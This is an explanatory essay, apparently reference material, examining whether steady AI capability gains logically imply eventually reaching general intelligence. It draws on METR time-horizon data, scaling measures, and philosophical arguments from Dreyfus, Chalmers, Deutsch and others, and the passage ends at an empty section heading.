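# Does steady incremental AI progress imply eventually reaching general intelligence?

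## What does the inference from steady progress to general intelligence claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one AI system to match skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. For most of the field's history, AI systems had narrow abilities. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. Large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, are much broader. The same model can write software, draft a contract and work on an open problem in mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether such models, or their successors, will become fully general. A very common argument is that AI keeps getting better, so it will eventually reach general intelligence.

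As of December 2026, the record behind that argument is strong but uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains on work relevant to AI research, based on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The models' judgment lags behind. When they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

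### The argument in premises

Written out, the inference has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI has improved steadily on some measure.
2. The improvement will continue.
3. General intelligence lies at a finite point on the same scale.
4. Nothing stops the process before that point.
5. Therefore AI will reach general intelligence.

The first premise is about the past. Steady progress means repeated improvement on a stated measure at a roughly constant rate, so the premise means little until someone names the measure and its scale. For example, if the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, progress is steady when counted in doublings but speeds up when counted in hours.

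The second premise is that further work will continue that trend. The third, which is easy to overlook, is that general intelligence lies on the scale along which AI is improving, close enough for continued progress to reach it. A chess rating, for example, could rise forever without reaching general intelligence. The fourth is that nothing will end the work itself, such as a war, a ban, or a shortage of money or chips.

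One of the plainest statements of the argument is *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), a TED talk by the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris with more than six million views. Harris makes three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, and the human brain shows that matter can have general intelligence. The second is that people will keep improving their machines because intelligence is so valuable to them. The third is that humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence, which extends the argument past AGI to machines far more capable than people. Harris says the rate of progress doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us ...". He allows one exception, "unless we are interrupted", but the only permanent interruptions he can think of are catastrophes on the scale of a nuclear war or an asteroid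 impact.

Lab leaders and forecasters more often give a date. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in late 2024 that "if you just eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you come to expect AGI by 2026 or 2027. Second Thoughts' blog post *AI is Racing Forward*, which quotes the remark, also reports that he thought a mild delay was likely and saw fewer and fewer convincing reasons why AGI would not arrive within a few years. This last view is a cautious form of the fourth premise.

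A newer version of the inference starts from the speed of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation of how much Anthropic's own models speed up the company's work. Cotra reads the findings as showing progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and writes that if this acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

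These statements concern different outcomes, so a forecast of one is not automatically a forecast of another. Harris uses "general intelligence" to mean an ability to think flexibly across domains, which is a looser standard than matching skilled humans at nearly everything. Second Thoughts describes Amodei's AGI as AI that can do anything people can do. Cotra's extrapolation ends at superintelligence, which exceeds human ability.

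### How a modern model is made

The first stage is pretraining. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the numbers so that the network would give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text.

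Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The research institute Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three metrics concentrated in those two fields, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

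The last stage happens while someone is using the model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, which lets it try an approach, detect an error and start again. Using more computing power on a question can therefore improve the answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this technique widely known. Developers also put models inside a harness, software that supplies tools and manages the steps of a long task, so the models can work as agents.

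How much each stage contributes is partly a matter of opinion. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training makes it accessible, and the harness lets the model apply it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes the other techniques as mostly ways of using an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

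The division matters for the first premise because one stage can slow down while another speeds up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's published figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining alone would have shown little steady progress in those years.

### What the progress measures record

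Three measures come up again and again in arguments about the trend, and each records something different.

Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of one quarter gives 1.39; one half gives 0.69; certainty gives zero. The average over all *N* tokens in the test text is the loss:

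loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(probability given to each token that actually came next)

A lower loss is better, and a loss of 0.69 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki published the loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz points out that the measure leaves out everything added after pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between developers who cut text into tokens differently.

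The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take; where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates. AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, for a task that takes a person time *t*,

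chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

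The horizon is also the standard example of steady progress. In METR's original data, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The rate depends partly on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard AI tests, into one score. Comparing models on individual benchmarks is difficult because easy tests stop separating strong models, hard tests can't separate weak ones, and few models have taken every test. The ECI estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so that models from different years can share a scale. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. Unlike time horizons, which are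 measured in hours, ECI scores have no everyday unit, and no score is defined as general intelligence.

### Three conclusions that people run together

"AI will reach general intelligence" can mean that it will do so eventually, that it will do so using current methods, or that it will do so soon. Each claim requires different evidence.

The weakest claim, which Harris defends, is that AGI will arrive eventually. It specifies no deadline or technique, so half a century without success would not refute it. Harris therefore treats the reply that AGI is 50 or 100 years away as beside the point. Whether continued improvement alone implies this claim is a question of logic, separate from any forecast.

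A further claim is that the present method, which uses large neural networks with pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning, will reach general intelligence without a basic change. Second Thoughts doubts this but accepts that progress is fast. Its main example is o1, whose ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning came from a new training approach and would not have come from making earlier models larger. The post expects that more breakthroughs of this kind may be needed, possibly including one in long-term memory. What counts as a basic change is debatable. Treating every new training technique as part of the present method makes the claim easier to defend but less informative.

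Whether general intelligence arrives soon depends on how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Second Thoughts makes this its central point, comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is fast but may still be a long way from the far shore. The time horizon allows a rough estimate of how long the crossing would take. In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. If, purely for illustration, general intelligence required a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the horizon would have to grow 375-fold, or double about 8.6 times. That would take about three years at 131 days per doubling, or about five at the older rate of seven months. Requiring ten working years instead would add only 3.3 doublings, a little over a year at the faster rate. Exponential trends make even large distances look short, which is why so many forecasts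 based on them give early dates. The calculation doesn't show whether being able to complete software tasks of any length amounts to general intelligence.

Forecasters who agree that general intelligence will eventually arrive can still disagree widely about when. In a debate between two AI researchers, introduced by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo gave odds above 50 percent that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20 percent.

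Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says current models lack basic learning capabilities and that this impairs their productivity. These views are consistent because Patel expects AI to automate AI research first. Today's kind of model would then not need to become general itself, as long as it was good enough at research to help find whatever comes next.

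### A vocabulary for slowing down

Disputes about the second premise usually begin when progress on some measure levels off. A **stall** is a period of little measured progress whose cause is not yet known. A stall is a **plateau** if it lasts because the method in use no longer yields gains, even when inputs grow. Inputs are the computing power, data, money and research effort that developers use to make progress, and returns are the progress made per unit of input. A **temporary slowdown** is a stall or slower period that ends once an input, a repair or a new technique arrives. A plateau and a temporary slowdown can look identical while they are happening.

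A **ceiling** is the highest level that a given method, or any method, can reach on a measure. Pretraining loss has a limit that no method can pass (strictly a floor, since lower is better), because no method can predict every next word of a text with certainty. Tests also have a maximum score, and when scores get close to it, the test can no longer show progress. This is called benchmark saturation. METR reported a related problem in May 2026, when it warned that its task collection could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A curve that flattens because of a test's limits is very little evidence about the models' abilities.

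An **S-curve**, or sigmoid, describes growth towards a ceiling. The simplest version, the logistic curve, is

level at time *t* = *C* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *C* is the ceiling and *k* sets the pace. Long before *t*₀ the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. At *t*₀, the inflection point, it has reached half its ceiling, and growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. A long run of steady doublings is therefore compatible with a ceiling further on.

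A **paradigm** is the basic method a field builds on. Much early AI research relied on symbolic rules that programmers wrote by hand, while the present paradigm relies on large neural networks trained on text. Each paradigm may have its own S-curve, so a field can keep progressing after one method levels off if another replaces it. If today's paradigm levelled off short of general intelligence, that would refute the claim that the present method will reach it. General intelligence would also be less likely to arrive soon, but whether it would ever arrive would remain an open question.

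## Does arrival follow logically from continued improvement?

Continued improvement does not logically imply arrival. A score can rise at every step forever and still never reach a given mark. The inference holds only if the later improvements are large enough and can lead to general intelligence, and steady progress guarantees neither.

### Three kinds of endless improvement

Suppose a score starts at zero and general intelligence requires 90, with both numbers chosen arbitrarily. "Steady" progress could eventually take the score past 90, or the score could keep rising without ever reaching it.

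The **capped series** closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 80 at each step. It gains 8 points, then 7.2, then 6.48. After *n* steps,

score = 80 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

Because 0.9^*n* shrinks but never reaches zero, the score keeps rising but never reaches 80. It passes 70 at step 20, so the same improvement would be enough if general intelligence required a score of only 70.

The **tenfold series** gains ten points each time developers multiply the input by ten. Starting from one unit of input,

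score = 10 × log₁₀(input)

This series has no ceiling, but reaching 90 points takes a billion units, 900 million of them for the last ten points. If developers double the input at every step, the score rises by about three points a step and passes 90 at step 30. If they add one unit at every step, reaching 90 takes about a billion steps. If the money runs out at a million units, the score stays at 60. The scaling laws of real language models have a different formula, but their gains also depend on multiplying the inputs. A graph of scores by date doesn't show this dependence, because the line stays straight for as long as spending keeps doubling.

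The **constant series** gains two points at every step. It reaches 90 at step 45 and eventually passes every finite mark.

| Step | Capped | Tenfold, input doubles each step | Tenfold, one unit added each step | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.1 | 30.1 | 10.4 | 20 |
| 20 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 13.2 | 40 |
| 50 | 79.6 | 150.5 | 17.1 | 100 |
| 100 | just under 80 | 301.0 | 20.0 | 200 |

After twenty steps the capped series has the highest score in the table, and it is the only one that can never arrive.

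### What would make the inference valid

A score passes its target if its future gains add up to more than the distance left. Infinitely many gains can still have a finite total. The capped series never passes its target because its gains total only 80.

The simplest way to repair the argument is to add a premise that every step gains at least some fixed amount *d*. If the target is a finite distance *D* away on the same scale, and progress isn't interrupted, the score must then reach it in at most *D*/*d* steps, rounded up.

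The repair requires more than is necessary. Suppose the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, with step *n* gaining 10/*n* points. The gains shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit and passes 90 at step 4,550. If each gain is instead half of the one before (10, 5, 2.5, 1.25), the first two gains are the same, but the total never exceeds 20. Progress that keeps slowing can therefore still reach general intelligence, but it can also continue forever without getting there.

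Harris's remark that any progress is enough is false as it stands, since the capped series rises forever without passing its cap. His assumption that humans are far from the peak of possible intelligence helps a little, because it implies that the best possible method could exceed the human level. But the method in use may have a much lower ceiling.

### How a change of scale changes the trend

Whether progress looks steady also depends on the units. Suppose an AI's time horizon doubles at every step. The time horizon formula, with *b* set to 1, then gives the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

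| Time horizon in hours | Doublings so far | Chance of success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 8 | 3 | 50% |
| 16 | 4 | 67% |
| 32 | 5 | 80% |
| 64 | 6 | 89% |

Each row describes one system in three ways. The three columns rank the systems identically but show progress differently. The first two show the familiar contrast between hours and doublings. In the third, progress speeds up until the 50 percent mark, then slows and flattens towards 100.

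The trick also works in the other direction. Take the capped series and define a new score:

new score = −ln(1 − old score/80)

After *n* steps the new score is about 0.105 × *n*. It rises by the same amount each step and eventually passes any finite value, although the old score still never reaches 80. An old score of 80 corresponds to infinity on the new scale, and an old score of 90 has no corresponding value. So a straight line is evidence that AI will reach general intelligence only if general intelligence has a finite value on the scale that makes the line straight.

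The philosopher David Chalmers runs into the same problem in *The Singularity* (2010). He defends the argument that human-level AI would lead to far more intelligent machines, but concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore uses only measures that fit our ordinary judgments of intelligence, and counts progress in ratios. If superintelligence means a hundred times the human score, and each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 percent, the 49th generation reaches that level. The arithmetic works, but someone still has to show that a real measure of intelligence grows this way.

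### The first step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a version of this objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the research organisation RAND. He reviewed work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by diminishing returns in most of these areas. Two leading researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon.

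He then asked whether AI's situation was like approaching the speed of light, where each further gain is harder than the last, as in the capped series, or like that of the man in the tree, who needs something other than more climbing. The moon's height is finite, and climbing does increase the man's height, but the tree ends before he can reach the moon.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named this mistake the first step fallacy. He knew machine translation, where researchers had quickly built mechanical dictionaries and many believed that a working system was close. He argued in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959) that the goal was out of reach. Dreyfus quotes his explanation that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

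Bar-Hillel later extended the point to AI in general. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel complained that researchers who get a computer to do something for the first time treat the remaining work as a technical exercise. He thought it was a much smaller step to get a computer to do something poorly than to get from there to doing it well.

Bar-Hillel's criticism assumes that AI researchers are moving toward the goal and have only misjudged how far away it is. Dreyfus thought this too generous. He argued that calling something a first step requires a reason to think that more steps of the same kind could reach the goal, and that the programs of the 1960s gave no such reason. He thought they might even be "strides in the opposite direction".

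Bar-Hillel's version therefore counts mainly against the claim that general intelligence will arrive soon, and Dreyfus's against the claim that the present method will get there. Neither refutes the claim that it will arrive eventually. In 1972 Dreyfus accepted that people could in principle build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being, and he directed his argument at digital computers. By 2012 he had gone further and wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. Pointing out the first step fallacy can't establish that, because it shows only that one reason for expecting success is bad, and AI could still succeed.

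AI researchers tended to answer Dreyfus's claims about what computers could never do. Papert (1968), in the MIT memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, makes fun of Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

The two best-known early projects, in chess and machine translation, turned out differently. The chess program that Dreyfus ridiculed lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, but it was a real first step, because searching through possible moves eventually beat the world champion on much faster machines. High-quality translation came from a different method, neural networks, which displaced the hand-built systems from about 2014. In the late 1950s the two projects looked much alike, and an observer could not have known from the early results alone which method would eventually succeed.

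### Is general intelligence on the same scale at all?

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) challenges a different premise, that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She lists this belief as the first of four fallacies. Admirers described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much larger. Mitchell thinks people who see a machine do one amazing thing too readily assume that the field has moved that much closer to general AI. She says the usual obstacle to such progress is common sense, the background knowledge people rely on without noticing.

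As evidence, she noted that neural networks often learn shortcuts, statistical associations that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in unfamiliar situations. She left open whether larger networks and more data would fix this or whether something more fundamental was missing.

Some of Mitchell's three examples have held up better than others. Deep Blue's skill at chess led to little outside chess. GPT-3's successors are far broader, so improvement at predicting text did bring many other abilities. This weakens the general form of her objection, because a single method has moved a long way from narrow towards general. It doesn't show that the method will produce every ability needed for general intelligence. To defend Mitchell's position today, someone has to name an ability that doesn't improve as the models do.

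In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch wrote that research on general intelligence had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, because a general intelligence differs in kind from every other program. He argued that it needs the ability to create new explanations, and that nobody understood how people do that. In the full essay, he compared building AGI without this understanding to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

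Climbing a tree brings you closer to the moon, but making a skyscraper taller brings it no closer to flying, because flight is not a height. If Deutsch is right, general intelligence is not a point on the scale of ordinary AI progress, so even an endless series of equal-sized improvements would never reach it.

Deutsch nonetheless thinks AGI must be possible, and he finds it plausible that a single idea is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". His argument therefore opposes only the claim about the present method. It is compatible with AGI arriving eventually, or even soon, since one person might have the idea next year without any sign of it in the earlier trend.

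Deutsch has since responded to a test proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would be convinced that a future GPT-8 had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the solution. GPT-8 would presumably descend from today's models, so he does not rule out that their line of development could lead to general intelligence.

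In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks also uses reaching the moon as an analogy, but to argue for uncertainty. He writes that two hundred years ago nobody could have shown whether chemical rockets would get there, because nobody knew enough about chemical reactions and the Earth's gravity. But we can be sure that winged aircraft never will. Brooks concludes that human-level intelligence is a very long way off and that nobody knows how long it will take.

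We know aircraft can't climb indefinitely because their wings need air, but comparing AI to aircraft can't establish that neural networks have a similar limit. The comparison does show that a method can improve for decades and still be the wrong one. Steady progress therefore doesn't by itself imply that current AI methods will reach general intelligence, though they still might.

### Brains as proof of possibility

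The most direct reply to this scepticism is Harris's starting point, that brains already have general intelligence. Deutsch himself relies on the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical process, including what a brain does, in as much detail as you like.

Chalmers develops the idea into two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that the emulation will behave intelligently because the brain does. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

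Chalmers considers several objections. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm captures, and Dreyfus holds that it doesn't follow symbolic rules. Chalmers answers that the brain could still be a mechanism in either case, and that engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same processes. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a perfect emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour, as does a definition based on matching skilled humans at tasks. He admits that nonphysical processes might affect the brain, though he sees little evidence that they do. He also admits that evolution might have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

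Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about Deutsch's essay, raises another difficulty by arguing that no algorithm can produce recognition, because applying a rule requires first recognising the things it applies to. If recognition also followed rules, it would need further recognition, and so on without end. One commenter replied that the regress can stop at something hardwired, and another suggested a neural network. The second suggestion looks stronger now, because neural networks recognise faces and speech without anyone writing rules for what a face or a word is. These networks run on ordinary computers, so recognition can be computed without explicit rules for it.

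The argument from brains succeeds, but its conclusion is modest. It shows that some physical system reaches 90 on the invented score, so the laws of physics don't impose a ceiling of 80 on everything, though a particular method can still have one. Brains also don't show that people will ever find an equivalent design, and some theorists argue that the search itself is computationally intractable. The argument supports eventual arrival if we also assume that people will keep looking and are able to succeed. It gives almost no evidence about whether the present method will get there, or when general intelligence might arrive.

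### Extendible methods and defeaters

Chalmers also distinguishes extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, from methods that aren't extendible. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same drawback, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because people can usually improve a program or a learning process after it first works.

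Chalmers uses this distinction to argue that human-level AI would soon lead to something better. Using it to argue that AI will reach human level takes an extra assumption, because a method can be extendible without its improvements adding up to that much. The capped series, for example, is extendible at every step. Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent and then one of 2.5 percent. If the gains keep halving forever, they compound to a total of about 21 percent.

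He also considers whether progress could stall at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve even though much better designs exist. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because there are so many ways to change a design. Designers can also move straight to a very different design that looks promising. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks AI as a whole will get stuck, but it doesn't defend the present method, since such a move may well mean abandoning it.

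Chalmers qualifies all his conclusions with the phrase "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him give the argument as a talk, took the phrase to exclude anything that might get in the way. Writing on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), he also complained that Chalmers would not define his key terms. If the phrase did mean that, the argument would show only that AI will arrive unless something prevents it.

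The published paper closes that loophole by defining a defeater as something that stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. A ceiling means they never had the ability, so Chalmers has to argue against ceilings and can't exclude them by definition. He acknowledges that resource shortages fall on the border between the two. In the tenfold series, for example, if the input stops at a million units, one could equally say that something has blocked the method or that the method was never feasible.

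With these qualifications, his argument is mainly that human-level AI will arrive eventually. "Before long" in his paper means within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He also rejected forecasts that only extrapolated hardware trends, because he thought the obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

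### Partial methods as parts of a later one

A method that doesn't reach general intelligence can still contribute to one that does. Chalmers argues that brain emulation may not be extendible, but that emulated brains running on fast hardware could help researchers find a method that is.

David Deutsch argued that the idea missing from AGI research must be compact, because humans have general intelligence and apes do not, yet the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is small. In the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader disputes this argument by supposing that intelligence requires parts A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees have the first three. D would then make the visible difference, but would do nothing alone. By the same reasoning, decades of work on A, B and C would have been real progress even if no system looked generally intelligent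 until D was added.

A commenter on Conscious Entities imagines researchers giving up on general intelligence and building many specialised systems instead. They then add a program that recognises each kind of problem and passes it to the right specialist. Sometimes a specialist solves a problem sent to it by mistake, so they add another program to detect such successes and keep them. Eventually, the commenter suggests, outsiders could no longer tell the collection from a general intelligence. Another reader objected that behaviour alone is not enough, since a giant table listing a response to every possible input would not be intelligent. That objection matters in philosophy of mind, but much less to the question of whether one AI system can match skilled humans at nearly all tasks.

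This reply weakens Dreyfus's claim that a step counts as progress only if more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. It supports the view that general intelligence will eventually arrive, and it makes an early arrival somewhat more plausible if most of the parts already exist. It doesn't support the claim that the current method will be enough, unless adding whatever is missing counts as using the same method.

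It also does not make eventual arrival certain. Suppose the capped series has reached 79.6 at step 50, and researchers then find a method that builds on it and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 120 at each step. The score passes 90 in three more steps. Suppose instead that the new method has a ceiling of 85, the one after that 87.5, and the next 88.75, with each new ceiling halving the distance to 90. Researchers would then keep making breakthroughs forever, each better than the last, without ever reaching 90.

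## Do the measures that keep rising measure general intelligence?

The invented scores above assume that general intelligence corresponds to a score of 90. With a real measure, someone has to show that it corresponds to any score at all. Computer chess scores rose for half a century, but no score ever corresponded to general intelligence.

### Chess ratings

A chess rating predicts results. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the usual system, in which a player's expected score per game, counting a win as one and a draw as half, is

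expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A player who is 400 points ahead expects to score about 0.91, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters.

In the late 1960s the MIT chess program Mac Hack was rated around 1,500, typical of a club player. In 1983 Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, reached master level, a rating above 2,200. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The best programs are now rated above 3,500 on lists based on their games against each other, while the human record is 2,882. Programs and humans rarely play each other, so the size of the gap is approximate.

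Programmers got these gains from faster chips, deeper searches and better ways of judging a position. A program that could beat any grandmaster still couldn't read a sentence. The rating also didn't measure the gains in breadth that did occur. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, using a separate training run for each game. This method was more general than those of its rivals.

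Rising scores are better evidence of general intelligence in large language models, because one model can take tests in dozens of subjects. It is harder to say how much of skilled people's work those tests cover, and METR's time horizon, the measure people most often extrapolate, is based mostly on software tasks.

### METR's November update

To find out how long a task takes, METR typically has about four people attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timing for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

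On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

Each doubling of the time horizon makes the next measurement harder, because METR needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old tasks were nearly saturated, and few were very long. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty new 32-hour replacement tasks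 would take 3,200 hours.

In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March that looked much too conservative, but the November figure of 27 hours, which comes from a different set of tasks, is close to it.

A horizon also depends on the test and on how the model is run. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and treats them as summaries of that one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model. The result also changes when a model can't write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes under this condition.

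### How robust the horizon is

METR's analysis treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons and their doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

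An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the trend, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. It also has little effect on a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast by only a little over four months at METR's latest rate.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, recent horizons are too low, and the true trend is faster than METR's. A stable slope in the past also doesn't establish the future trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves that are similar over the past but give very different forecasts.

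### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether the two rises are equally hard. They reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve *f*, which the data could bend but which could never fall:

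log-odds of success = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the human time, *α* is the ability of the particular AI, and *β* is the same for every AI. A fuller version adds a difficulty for each task, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. It also accounts for an AI's tendency to repeat its successes and failures on a task. If repeated runs were independent, about 60 percent of the AI–task pairs would have shown all successes or all failures, but 83 percent did.

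The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a longer task is hardly any harder for an AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. On tasks left out of the fitting, both of Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted success better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their scoring measures. Much of the improvement in prediction came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

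This affects the past trend more than the current one, since the best models left the flat stretch some time ago. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than METR's should continue to follow a straight line. If the curve flattens again, a small improvement could make the horizon jump. If it steepens, large improvements would barely move the horizon, and an observer might mistake that for a stall.

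They also plotted each AI's ability, *α*, directly. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart is a good record of how AIs have improved on METR's tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. They assumed, but did not test, that those tasks represent real work. Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AIs. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

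### The missing interval scale

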